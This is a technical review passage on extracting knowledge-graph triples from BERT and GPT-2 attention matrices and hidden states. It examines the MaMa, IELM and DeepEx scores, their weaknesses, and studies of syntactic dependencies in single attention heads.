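# Reading knowledge triples out of transformer attention and embeddings, and what such readouts miss

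## Triples, attention matrices and embeddings

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to words based on other words. Such a network picks up a good deal of factual information from training on large amounts of text, and since 2019 researchers have tried to read that information from the network's internal numbers instead of prompting the model for it. They usually represent each fact as a triple of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Dylan, occupation, songwriter).

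### Facts as triples

A collection of triples makes up a knowledge graph, in which entities are nodes and relations are labelled links between them. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, use roughly this definition but acknowledge that it remains contentious. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) likewise finds no widely accepted formal definition. The disagreement is partly over whether a knowledge graph must include extras such as a reasoning engine, which matters little here. The most important knowledge graph for this topic is Wikidata, which volunteers build and anyone can consult. It gives every entity and relation an identifier, so Bob Dylan is Q392 whatever name a text uses for him.

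An editor who does not know a fact leaves the link out, so a missing triple is not necessarily false. A correct fact from a model can therefore count as an error because nobody has entered it in Wikidata. Triples alone also cannot express quantified statements, such as Hogan and colleagues' example "all capitals are cities", which require rules or a formal vocabulary on top of the links. If a model contains something of that kind, a list of triples will not show it.

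Triple extraction from text predates the models discussed here. Traditional systems looked for instances of a fixed list of relations. Open information extraction, which Banko and colleagues introduced in 2007, doesn't use such a list. It extracts whatever relations it finds, in the text's own words (Niklaus, Cetto and colleagues, 2018, *A Survey on Open Information Extraction*). From "Dylan is a songwriter", it would produce (Dylan, is, songwriter).

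Wang, Liu and Song (2020), in *Language Models are Open Knowledge Graphs*, use this sentence as their running example and translate the result into Wikidata's terms as (Bob Dylan Q392, occupation P106, songwriter Q753110). "Is" could also stand for nationality or gender, so the translation has to determine that here it means occupation. A fixed list of relations avoids this problem, as *Deep Neural Approaches to Relation Triplets Extraction* (2021) points out, but requires a large body of text with matching triples for training.

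### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first splits its input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into pieces. For simplicity, we assume that "Dylan is a songwriter" becomes four tokens, one per word.

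For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a fixed vector stored for that vocabulary entry. The embedding of "Dylan" is the same whether the text is about Bob Dylan or Dylan Thomas. The operations that follow don't account for word order by themselves, so the model also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The result passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

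The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several parallel units, the attention heads. Each attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To work out how much token i should draw on token j, it takes the dot product of i's query with j's key. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole step is

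softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The division by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products would push softmax into a region where training barely progresses.

The attention matrix is softmax(QKᵀ/√d). For the example sentence, it has four rows and four columns. Each row corresponds to the token that receives information, and the weights in that row add up to one.

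Take the row for "a", in a model where tokens can draw only on themselves and on earlier tokens, and suppose that the scores after scaling are 2 for "Dylan", 1 for "is" and 0 for "a" itself (the numbers are invented). Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Songwriter" comes later in the sentence. The model sets its score to minus infinity, which gives a weight of zero. The attention head's output for "a" is then

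0.67 × value("Dylan") + 0.24 × value("is") + 0.09 × value("a").

If the three value vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output would be about (0.76, 0.33).

This row gives the proportions of the mixture but not its contents. If the value vector of "Dylan" were close to zero, a weight of 0.67 would contribute almost nothing. A large weight also does not have to mean a strong match. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would produce exactly the same row as 2, 1 and 0, and because the weights must sum to one, some token receives a sizeable share even when none is relevant.

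The model concatenates the outputs of a layer's attention heads and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads per layer, arguing that a single head would average away distinctions between kinds of information. They also noted that many heads seemed to behave in ways related to the sentence's syntax and meaning, an observation that many researchers later tested.

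The MLP part of the layer transforms each token's vector independently of the others. It expands the vector, applies a simple non-linear function and shrinks it again. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the vector expands from 768 numbers to 3,072, according to *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025). An attention matrix does not directly record this step, although intervention experiments indicate that MLP layers play a large part in recalling facts.

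Both parts add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. The running total for a token at a given layer is its hidden state, or contextual embedding. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and much other recent work call it the "residual stream". The hidden state of "songwriter" starts as an embedding plus a position vector, and a few layers up it may contain a good deal of information about Dylan. After the last layer, the model converts hidden states into probabilities over the vocabulary. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, the matrix for this conversion is the transposed embedding table.

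The word "head" has three unrelated meanings in this literature. In work on knowledge graphs, it can mean the first entity of a triple. *Domain-specific Knowledge Graphs* (2020) gives (subject, predicate, object) and (head, relation, tail) as two notations for the same fact. In work on transformers, it means an attention head. In grammar, it means the word on which another word depends, and Niklaus and colleagues use it this way when they describe links between "head tokens". Wang and colleagues use two of these senses on one page. From here on, "subject" and "object" refer to the entities in a triple, "attention head" always appears in full, and "governor" refers to the grammatical head.

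### BERT and GPT-2

Most of the founding experiments used one of two families of transformer. One is Google's BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). It lets every token draw on the tokens to both its left and its right. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts the originals from the context on both sides. A special mask token replaces 80% of the chosen tokens. Because real inputs contain no masks, another 10% are replaced with random tokens and the remaining 10% are left unchanged. The model also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The training text was English Wikipedia, at 2,500 million words, and a corpus of books with 800 million.

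Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on about 8 million web pages (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). Its only training task was to predict the next word (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Each token in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, as in the worked row above.

Devlin et al. and Radford et al. give the layer counts and vector sizes below. The attention head counts for GPT-2 come from *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* for the two smaller versions and *When Attention Collapses* (2024) for the two larger ones.

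| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Attention heads in total | Vector size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| BERT Large | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 144 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 | 384 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 20 | 720 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Each attention head produces one matrix per input, so GPT-2 XL produces 1,200 matrices for a single sentence. Some newer models have fewer heads. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts 1,152 in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and 512 in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Large models can have many more. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) lists 80 layers of 64 heads for Llama3-70B, which makes 5,120.

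The difference in direction matters for reading facts off hidden states. In GPT-2, the hidden states of a "Dylan" at the very start of the input depend only on that token, so they are identical in "Dylan is a songwriter" and "Dylan is a plumber". If a researcher finds "songwriter" in them, it cannot have come from the rest of the sentence. In BERT, the hidden state for "Dylan" draws on all four tokens from the first layer onwards, so the same finding could be a copy of the last word. The attention matrices differ too. BERT has separate weights from "Dylan" to "is" and from "is" to "Dylan", which need not be equal, whereas in GPT-2 the weight from "Dylan" to "is" is always zero.

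### Where a readout can look

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's internal quantities into statements a person can read. Readouts with trained parameters of their own, typically a small classifier on top of the hidden states, are called probes. The internal quantities are attention matrices, embeddings, hidden states and weights, which are the learned matrices inside the layers. The model computes attention matrices and hidden states for each text it processes, while embeddings and weights stay fixed after training.

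In GPT-2 small, attention uses four 768 by 768 matrices per layer, or about 28 million parameters over twelve layers. The MLPs contain twice as many, about 57 million, and the embedding table has 50,257 rows of 768, which adds 39 million. The sum is close to the 124 million that *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* reports. Only the query and key matrices enter directly into the attention weights, and they contain about 14 million parameters, or 11% of the total. This share understates how much an attention matrix can reflect, since the hidden states that go into the upper layers already carry the effects of everything below. Still, most of what the model has learned lies in places that an attention matrix shows indirectly at best.

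### Stated, stored and used

Suppose a readout returns the triple (Dylan, is, songwriter). Papers in this field tend to conflate three claims about such a result, each of which can be true without the others: that the input states the fact, that the model has stored it, and that the model uses the quantity the triple was read from.

Whether the input states the fact depends only on the text. Wang and colleagues run BERT and GPT-2 over English Wikipedia and assemble triples by following large attention weights from one noun phrase to another, so the words of each triple appear in the sentence the model is processing. But a sentence can contain a proposition without asserting it. Niklaus and colleagues give the example "Early scientists believed that the earth is the center of the universe", from which an extractor that ignores "Early scientists believed" takes the triple (the earth, is the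 center of, the universe).

A model has stored a fact if its weights make the fact recoverable when the input doesn't reveal it. Wang and colleagues make this stronger claim when they call the attention matrices "the container of the knowledge in the pre-trained LM", but the model computes these matrices afresh for each sentence and keeps none of them, so they can't literally be the container. They may reflect stored knowledge, but a correct triple from a sentence that states it is weak evidence that they do. If the sentence is changed to "Dylan is a plumber" and the readout then returns (Dylan, is, plumber), it was following the text all along. The evidence is especially weak for GPT-2, because Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages from its training data. The model may have learned the same facts from elsewhere on the web, but the input sentence is the simpler explanation. Wang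 and colleagues contrast their method with LAMA, a 2019 benchmark in which the model has to fill a blank in a statement, and stress that theirs generates the whole triple from a sentence. This is more convenient, but the model no longer has to supply a missing fact, which is the part of the test that bears on storage.

A model uses a quantity for a fact if changing that quantity while the model runs (an intervention) changes what the model outputs about the fact. Even when the extraction score is good, a high attention weight from "is" to "Dylan" might only help select the right form of the verb, with no bearing on anyone's occupation, or it might not affect the output at all.

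A model can also store and use a fact without that fact appearing in any attention matrix. When GPT-2 continues "Dylan worked as a" with "songwriter", the fact comes from the weights and determines the output. But an attention matrix has rows and columns only for tokens in the input, and "songwriter" was not yet in the input, so no entry in any of the model's attention matrices could have linked it to Dylan.

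## Facts extracted from attention matrices and scored against knowledge graphs

MaMa ("Match and Map"), a 2020 system by Wang and colleagues, assembles triples by following attention weights in BERT or GPT-2. It then translates them into the vocabulary of an existing knowledge graph, which makes it possible to count how many are correct. By that count, MaMa did better than established extraction software. It is harder to say how much the language model contributed, because MaMa also relies on several other programs and some manual work.

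### How the search builds a triple

In each sentence, MaMa first uses the software library spaCy to mark the noun phrases, then treats every pair of them as a possible subject and object. A sentence with six noun phrases has 15 such pairs. MaMa uses the language model only after pairing the phrases, when the model's attention weights determine which words express the relation.

To get those weights, MaMa runs the model over the sentence once, without further training, and averages the matrices of all attention heads in the last layer. This gives one weight for each ordered pair of tokens but discards the differences between heads.

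A beam search then looks for a path from the subject to the object, extending several partial candidates in parallel and keeping only the best six. The START action opens a candidate with the subject and a score of zero. YIELD appends a token from later in the sentence and adds the attention weight between the candidate's last token and the new one to the score. STOP closes the candidate once it reaches the object, and the tokens added between the subject and object form the relation.

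Wang and colleagues give the weights below for "Dylan is a songwriter". Each row represents a token receiving information, and dashes mark entries the search skips because they don't lead forwards.

| | Dylan | is | a | songwriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan | – | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| is | – | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a | – | – | – | 0.2 |

With a beam of one, the search moves from "Dylan" to "is", because 0.3 is the largest weight in the first row, and then from "is" to "songwriter" for another 0.4. The total is 0.7 and the triple is (Dylan, is, songwriter). With a beam of six, all four possible routes survive to the end, and their scores look like this:

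| Relation words | Score with the weights above | Score if every weight equals w |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | w |
| a | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 2w |
| is | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 2w |
| is a | 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 3w |

So the intended relation ties with "is a", because the search adds weights and a sum of positive numbers grows with each extra word. Multiplying the weights, as with probabilities, would have separated the two routes (0.12 against 0.012).

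In the last column, all the weights are equal, so the matrix contains no information. The longest route wins, and the search returns (Dylan, is a, songwriter), which is nearly the same triple and arguably better English. This is an illustration with one very short sentence, not an experimental finding. The result also depends on a detail in the appendix. Wang and colleagues divide the summed score by the length of the fact to penalise long ones, but they don't define length. If it means the number of steps, "is" wins with their weights (0.35 against 0.23), and equal weights produce a four-way tie. If it means the number of tokens, including subject and object, "is" also wins with their weights, but the longest route wins with equal weights (0.75w against 0.67w for "is").

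In practice, the search may have even fewer words to choose from. spaCy's noun phrases tend to include the article, judging by triples in the appendix such as (Mike, was, A First-Rate Journalist). If "a songwriter" is a single phrase, "is" is the only word left between subject and object. MaMa also extracted (Bashardost, left, Pakistan) from "Bashardost left Pakistan for France in 1981", where "left" was the only available relation.

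Longer sentences do offer a choice of phrases. In a sample sentence that begins "Fignon continued cycling during and after a stint in the Army", the eight words between "Fignon" and "the Army" contain 36 different unbroken phrases. MaMa extracted "during and after a stint in", which omits the verb.

Three filters then remove weak candidates. First, the score must exceed 0.005, which according to Wang and colleagues eliminates errors like (Rolling Stone, wrote, pop song), taken from a sentence in which the magazine wrote something about pop songs. Second, the relation must occur with enough different subject-object pairs across the corpus, with a threshold of 10, to rule out overly specific relations such as "signed to Sam Peckinpah's film". Third, the relation words must be consecutive in the sentence.

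Only the score filter depends on attention. The other two filters come from ReVerb, an extraction program that predates transformers. The score filter's threshold of 0.005 is low. If attention were spread evenly over a sentence of N tokens, each token would receive 1/N, and a one-word relation would pass the filter in any sentence of up to about 130 tokens, even under the stricter reading of the length correction.

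### The same search in GPT-2

The example matrix could come from BERT but not from GPT-2, where "Dylan" can't attend to later words. In GPT-2, the left-to-right search as described would give every candidate a score of zero, and the score filter would delete them all. But MaMa got its best results with GPT-2 XL, so the actual program must differ from that description.

MaMa also runs the search from right to left, and in that direction GPT-2's weights are not zero. But Wang and colleagues introduce this second run for facts that a sentence states in reverse order, such as "said Jason Forcier, a vice president at battery maker A123 Systems Inc.", where the company is the subject of the relation in the knowledge graph. They don't explain how the second run would return an ordinary fact, such as Dylan's occupation, with the subject and object in the right order. Perhaps the program reads the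 matrix transposed, so that the step from "Dylan" to "is" is scored with the attention weight from "is" to "Dylan". In either case, the scores would measure how much later words attend to earlier ones, which is not what the published example shows.

The nth token in GPT-2 can only divide its attention among the first n tokens. If attention is spread evenly in "Dylan is a songwriter", "is" puts 1/2 on each token it can see, "a" puts 1/3, and "songwriter" puts 1/4. The route from "Dylan" to "songwriter" through "is" then scores 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, and the route through "is a" scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 1.08. If the length correction means dividing by the number of steps, these scores become 0.375 and 0.361, the other two routes score lower, and completely flat attention would return (Dylan, is, songwriter). Dividing by the number of tokens instead would put "is a" slightly ahead. This is a toy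 sentence, but it shows that GPT-2's backward-only design favours words near the start of the sentence before the model has learned anything.

### From words to Wikidata

The triples so far consist of words from the sentence. To compare them with a knowledge graph, MaMa has to identify the entities and the relation.

For Wikidata, MaMa looks up each noun phrase in a dictionary of the entities a name can refer to. If a name matches several entities, MaMa compares the surrounding words using GloVe, an older set of word embeddings unrelated to BERT or GPT-2. A separate program works out what pronouns refer to. For TAC KBP, the second reference graph, MaMa links to entity annotations that come with the data.

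Wang and colleagues match phrases to knowledge graph relations using a table they built in advance. If the pairs of entities connected by a phrase often stand in a particular relation in the knowledge graph, the phrase probably expresses that relation. For example, "was born in" would map to place of birth. One author then checked the top 15 phrases for each relation and kept the correct ones, which took about a day. The paper's claim to work without human supervision therefore applies to the search but not quite to the whole pipeline.

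The published samples show how much the translation can contribute. The search returned a comma as the relation in a sentence about "Marshall, a Tony Award-winning Broadway producer", and MaMa mapped it to Marshall's job title. "Al-Hakim is the head of Supreme Iraqi Islamic Council" produced (Al-Hakim, is, Supreme Iraqi Islamic Council), which MaMa mapped to membership of an organisation. It also mapped "was", in the triple about Mike the journalist, to a job title. A comma and two forms of "to be" give little indication of which relation holds, so the types of the linked entities, which MaMa's table takes into account, must have determined these mappings.

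### The scores

In TAC KBP, a shared evaluation task from 2013, systems receive an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employed by", and search 3.9 million documents for the missing object. For the much larger Wikidata comparison, Wang and colleagues ran MaMa over the roughly 6 million articles of English Wikipedia and compared the output with 27.4 million Wikidata facts.

Precision is the share of returned facts that match the reference, and recall is the share of reference facts that the system finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The baselines are two existing extraction programs, Stanford OpenIE and OpenIE 5.1, which rely on linguistic analysis of the sentence. Their triples went through the same translation step as MaMa's.

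| System | Reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE 5.1 | TAC KBP | 56.98 | 14.54 | 23.16 |
| Stanford OpenIE | TAC KBP | 61.55 | 17.35 | 27.07 |
| MaMa, BERT Large | TAC KBP | 61.69 | 18.99 | 29.05 |
| MaMa, GPT-2 small | TAC KBP | 61.62 | 18.17 | 28.07 |
| MaMa, GPT-2 XL | TAC KBP | 62.69 | 19.47 | 29.72 |
| Stanford OpenIE | Wikidata | 23.32 | 13.09 | 16.77 |
| MaMa, BERT Large | Wikidata | 29.52 | 16.56 | 21.22 |
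| MaMa, GPT-2 XL | Wikidata | 31.32 | 17.42 | 22.39 |

MaMa beats Stanford OpenIE by 2.65 points of F1 on TAC KBP and 5.62 on Wikidata. This is a respectable result for a simple search that doesn't use the grammatical analysis Stanford OpenIE depends on, but MaMa still misses about four out of five reference facts.

Wang and colleagues examined the errors of the GPT-2 XL version by hand in 100 documents. In 33.1% of the errors, the relation was right but spaCy had marked the wrong noun phrase. Another 18.3% came from gaps in the relation table. A further 23.8% were correct statements counted as errors because Wikidata lacked them, such as that Bob Dylan had lived in Nashville. If that share holds generally, the true precision on Wikidata is about 48% instead of 31%.

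The remaining errors, roughly a quarter, are wrong or uninformative relation phrases, the only part that attention is responsible for. This share is limited evidence in attention's favor, because short sentences gave the search few chances to go wrong and the relation table silently discards any unapproved phrase.

The facts that MaMa could not fully translate give a better idea of its output without the check that translation provides. In another hand check of 100 documents, Wang and colleagues judged 35.3% of the untranslated facts from the Wikipedia run to be true. Of these true facts, 83.2% had at least one part in Wikidata. For example, Wikidata has both entities in (Bob Dylan, tour with, the Grateful Dead) but not the relation. Among the false facts, 45.5% of the errors came from spaCy's noun phrases and 13.6% from entity linking or the relation table. The remaining two fifths had bad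 relation phrases, as in (Dylan, made, his breakthrough), so attention accounts for a noticeably larger share of the errors here than among the translated facts.

### The search as a benchmark

Two years later, in *IELM*, Wang, Liu and Song (2022) turned almost the same search, with the same beam size and thresholds, into a benchmark for language models. They tested it on four datasets. TAC KBP-OIE and Wikidata-OIE are versions of the two comparisons above. CaRB and Re-OIE2016 are standard tests of open information extraction, for which people read sentences and wrote down the triples they contain.

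These are F1 scores for two versions of the attention search and some of the competing systems:

| System | CaRB | Re-OIE2016 | TAC KBP-OIE | Wikidata-OIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention search, BERT Large | 21.2 | 34.1 | 29.1 | 24.0 |
| Attention search, GPT-2 XL | 22.7 | 35.0 | 29.7 | 24.4 |
| Stanford OpenIE | 23.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 16.8 |
| OpenIE4 | 48.8 | 68.3 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| IMOJIE | 53.5 | 76.2 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
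| OpenIE6 | 54.0 | 76.7 | 23.9 | 20.3 |

The attention search outscores every other system on the two factual datasets, but on the standard ones OpenIE6 scores more than twice as high. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to training, since OpenIE6 and IMOJIE learned from data for this task and the attention search didn't. Training can't be the whole explanation, because OpenIE4 uses hand-written linguistic rules and also scores twice or nearly twice as high. Wang and colleagues also attribute 30% of the errors in finding subjects and objects to spaCy. They note that the search looks for relation words only between the subject and object, while 16.9% of the correct triples have relation words elsewhere, as in "Born in Glasgow, Fisher is a graduate of the London Opera Centre." Recovering all of those triples would add at most 17 points of recall. On Re-OIE2016, this would bring GPT-2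 XL to about 60%, still well below OpenIE6's 78%.

A difference in scoring seems at least as important. The system's relation words have to match the words a person chose on the standard datasets, but only have to lead to the right entry in the relation table on the factual ones. TAC KBP-OIE has only 41 relations, so a clumsy phrase can easily count as correct, as the comma did. The search therefore does well where its choice of words matters less. Stanford OpenIE shows a similar pattern on TAC KBP-OIE, where it comes second to the attention search despite weak results on the standard datasets, but it comes last on Wikidata-OIE.

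The setup of the TAC KBP-OIE comparison also slightly favored Wang and colleagues' method. They chose the settings of its attention search on a held-out fifth of the TAC KBP queries, but for the competitors they used whichever confidence threshold had worked best on Re-OIE2016. Their method led by only 2.6 points, so it would be useful to know how Stanford OpenIE would have scored with a threshold tuned on TAC KBP.

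Wikidata-OIE's reference answers were generated automatically, because no one has marked 27 million facts in Wikipedia by hand. If a sentence mentions two entities and Wikidata has a relation between them, that relation counts as the correct answer for the sentence. An annotator checked 100 sentences and found 93% of these answers to be right. But the same program links names to entities in both the reference and the systems' output, and it scores only 64.5 on a standard test, compared with 82.4 for a supervised linker. If it makes the same mistake in both, the mistake counts as a match. This benefits all systems, so it affects the absolute scores more than the ranking.

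The 2020 and 2022 papers differ in several places. GPT-2 XL's score on Wikidata rose from 22.39 to 24.4 and BERT Large's from 21.22 to 24.0, while Stanford OpenIE's stayed the same to the first decimal. The error analysis has the same three percentages in both papers, but the 2020 version attributes them to GPT-2 XL and the 2022 version to BERT Large. Two models are unlikely to produce the same three figures, so one of the attributions is probably a mistake. Both papers found that averaging over attention heads works better than taking the largest weight, but they give opposite reasons. In 2020, Wang and colleagues explained that averaging is more sensitive to the few tokens on which attention concentrates, while the 2022 paper says it is less sensitive to them. These discrepancies don't undermine the main result, but they suggest treating the papers' explanations as guesses.

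### Does the score track what the model knows?

Wang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of stored knowledge, and in 2022 as a lower bound on it. The input sentences already state the facts, so the scores alone can't show that the knowledge was stored. But the table of results allows two indirect tests of this.

If the search recovers stored facts, a model that stores many more of them should do much better. The largest GPT-2 has about 13 times as many parameters as the smallest (1,558 million against 117 million), but its F1 on TAC KBP is only 1.65 points higher. Wang and colleagues suspected that the gain was small because TAC KBP has relatively few reference facts, and they pointed to a larger improvement on Wikidata. They had run only one GPT-2 on Wikidata, though, so that improvement was over BERT Large rather than a smaller GPT-2. The 2022 benchmark includes all four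 GPT-2 sizes, and the gain there from smallest to largest is 1.2 points, less than on TAC KBP.

The other test is whether training on Wikipedia helps. BERT's training text included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, so if memory of those articles helps, BERT's lead should be larger on Wikidata-OIE, where the search runs over Wikipedia articles, than on TAC KBP-OIE. In the 2022 benchmark, BERT Base leads the smallest GPT-2 by 0.5 points on Wikidata-OIE and 0.7 on TAC KBP-OIE, and BERT Large leads GPT-2 medium by 0.5 and 0.4. Training on Wikipedia therefore makes no visible difference. The two families also differ in other ways, most obviously in the direction of their attention, and GPT-2 may have learned many of the same facts from other sources, but the result is still not what one would expect from a readout of memory.

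Model size matters more on Re-OIE2016, where the exact words count. GPT-2 gains 4.7 points from its smallest to its largest version, and BERT gains the same from Base to Large. Attention in larger models seems somewhat better at indicating which words connect a subject to an object. This is a linguistic skill that may have little to do with how many facts the model has stored.

### DeepEx and the value of ranking

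Between these two papers, *Zero-Shot Information Extraction as a Unified Text-to-Triple Translation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) improved the method considerably. Its system, DeepEx, also searches to the left and right of the subject-object pair and, more importantly, adds a second model that ranks the candidates.

The ranking model is a BERT Base with additional training on about 4 million matching sentences and triples, drawn from Wikipedia abstracts and Wikidata. In each training step, it receives N sentences and their N triples and has to tell which belong together. It computes a vector uᵢ for each sentence and vᵢ for each triple, and measures how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them. The loss for sentence i is

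−log [exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(uᵢ, vₖ))]

where k runs over all triples in the batch. The final loss averages this with a second term, in which one triple faces all the sentences. Suppose there are just two triples, and a sentence has a similarity of 0.8 with its own and 0.2 with the other. The fraction is 2.23/(2.23 + 1.22) = 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. Training lowers it by moving matching vectors closer together and the others apart.

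On OIE2016, an older version of the standard test, DeepEx reached an F1 of 72.6, compared with 36.6 for MaMa and 67.0 for the supervised system RnnOIE. On three smaller datasets, DeepEx scored between 85 and 91 and MaMa between 33 and 54. Wang and colleagues call this "zero-shot" because DeepEx doesn't train on the test tasks. But its ranking model was trained on millions of examples to match triples to sentences, which is closely related to those tasks.

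To find out which parts mattered, they removed or replaced them one at a time and measured the results on the development portion of OIE2016:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepEx | 70.9 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| Attention from BERT Base instead of BERT Large | 71.9 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Search only between subject and object | 68.9 | 65.7 | 67.3 |
| Candidates from RnnOIE instead of the attention search | 72.2 | 60.8 | 66.0 |
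| No ranking model | 39.6 | 38.1 | 38.8 |

Without the ranking model, DeepEx loses 33.5 points and ends up close to MaMa's level. It loses 6.3 points when RnnOIE supplies the candidates instead of the attention search. Wang and colleagues interpret the 6.3 points as a sign of the knowledge in the pre-trained model. But with RnnOIE's candidates, precision is slightly higher than in the full system and only recall falls, so the attention search seems to help mainly by giving the ranking model more correct candidates to choose from. A search with a poor attention matrix might do the same if it kept enough candidates.

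DeepEx also gives some evidence on whether such triples come from the text or from memory. Wang and colleagues list cases in which a language model had to fill in a blank and gave a wrong answer from memory, even with relevant sentences as context. In one case, the input sentence stated that Nicholas Liverpool died in Miami. The language model answered London, but DeepEx returned Miami, so the readout followed the sentence even though recall gave a different answer. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it is clearly the better behaviour for extracting information from documents.

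### Direction, schema and forced answers

Garg, Roy and Sheth (2022), in *Can Language Models Capture Graph Semantics?*, criticised MaMa because links in a knowledge graph have a direction, while sentences don't always mention the subject first. The two-way search partly answers this objection, but it doesn't settle which run to trust when both return a triple. Garg and colleagues also describe the attention matrix as undirected, which is an overstatement because the weights between two tokens can differ by direction, even in BERT.

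Their point about schema, meaning the types of entities and the relations allowed between them, is stronger. An attention weight is a single number, so it can link "Dylan" to "is" but can't indicate whether "is" refers to an occupation or a nationality. MaMa gets that information from its entity linker and relation table. The schema of a knowledge graph built this way comes from Wikidata's editors and the authors' manual check.

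Garg and colleagues also object that following the largest weight discards other relations between the same two entities, and that the search produces relations even where the sentence doesn't express any. A beam of six reduces the first problem. The second is harder to fix because the attention weights in each row must add up to one, so there is always some route between two noun phrases, and only the filters can reject a spurious triple. Raising the score threshold would help only if unrelated noun phrases reliably had lower weights between them, and Garg and colleagues expect a good threshold to be difficult to choose.

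Their own experiment adds little to these arguments. They gave a transformer for medical records the links between diagnoses and treatments as its initial attention weights, trained it to keep the attention of successive layers similar, and tried to recover the original graph from the last layer. The layers did become more similar, but by their account the recovered graph missed the original's meaning. They don't give a score for the recovery, and a model of this kind may behave quite differently from BERT or GPT-2.

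### The comparison nobody ran

One could easily measure what attention contributes to MaMa's scores by replacing the attention matrix with random numbers, equal weights or weights that shrink with the distance between two words, while leaving the noun phrases, the filters and the translation into Wikidata unchanged. The difference in F1 would be the language model's contribution. Wang and colleagues don't report such a baseline for MaMa, IELM or DeepEx in the main text or appendices.

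Comparing MaMa with Stanford OpenIE does not isolate the contribution of attention. The two systems select subjects and objects by different rules, so MaMa's 2.65-point lead could come from spaCy's noun phrases or from the frequency filter. The DeepEx experiment that swaps in RnnOIE has the same limitation, because RnnOIE also changes which subjects and objects enter the ranking.

Some results suggest that an uninformative matrix would score lower. In MaMa's tuning experiments, the last layer worked better than the average of all layers. DeepEx lost 3.1 points when the attention came from BERT Base instead of BERT Large, with everything else unchanged. But these experiments only compare trained models or layers with each other, so they don't measure how far the score would drop with an uninformative matrix. The drop could be anywhere from a few points to nearly the whole score. The toy calculations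 above make a small drop plausible for short sentences, but attention has more room to help with sentences like the one about Fignon, which has dozens of possible phrases.

Even a large drop would not settle whether the model stores the facts, since attention could guide the search to the right words through grammar alone. A model can learn that "is" connects "Dylan" to "songwriter" without storing any facts about him.

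## Syntactic and semantic relations found in attention heads and embeddings

MaMa's search could have found the right relation words through grammar alone, so it matters how much grammar an attention matrix contains. Linguists have annotated large collections of sentences by hand, recording each word's governor (the word it depends on) and the type of link between the two. For example, in "Dylan is a songwriter", "a" depends on "songwriter" as its determiner. From 2019 on, several groups compared such annotations with the attention weights and hidden states of BERT and GPT-2. They found a few attention heads that clearly match some relations, but none that captures the grammar of whole sentences.

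### Single attention heads in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of BERT Base's 144 attention heads separately, without training anything. They took the other word that a given word attends to most as the attention head's prediction of that word's governor. They also tested the opposite direction, in which the governor attends to its dependent. When BERT split a word into several tokens, they summed the attention to those tokens and averaged the attention from them. They checked the predictions against annotated Wall Street Journal articles.

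Many of these answers are predictable from English word order alone. For example, a determiner often comes right before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each attention head with a baseline that always predicts the word at whichever fixed distance works best for the relation.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT Large with different annotated text. They ignored the direction of the links and added a BERT with random weights as a further comparison. These are the accuracies in percent for six relations that both papers report. "Subject" and "direct object" here are grammatical terms for words that depend on a verb, not for the entities of a triple.

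| Relation | BERT Base, best attention head | Fixed distance | BERT Large, best attention head | Fixed distance | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Auxiliary verb | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
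| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

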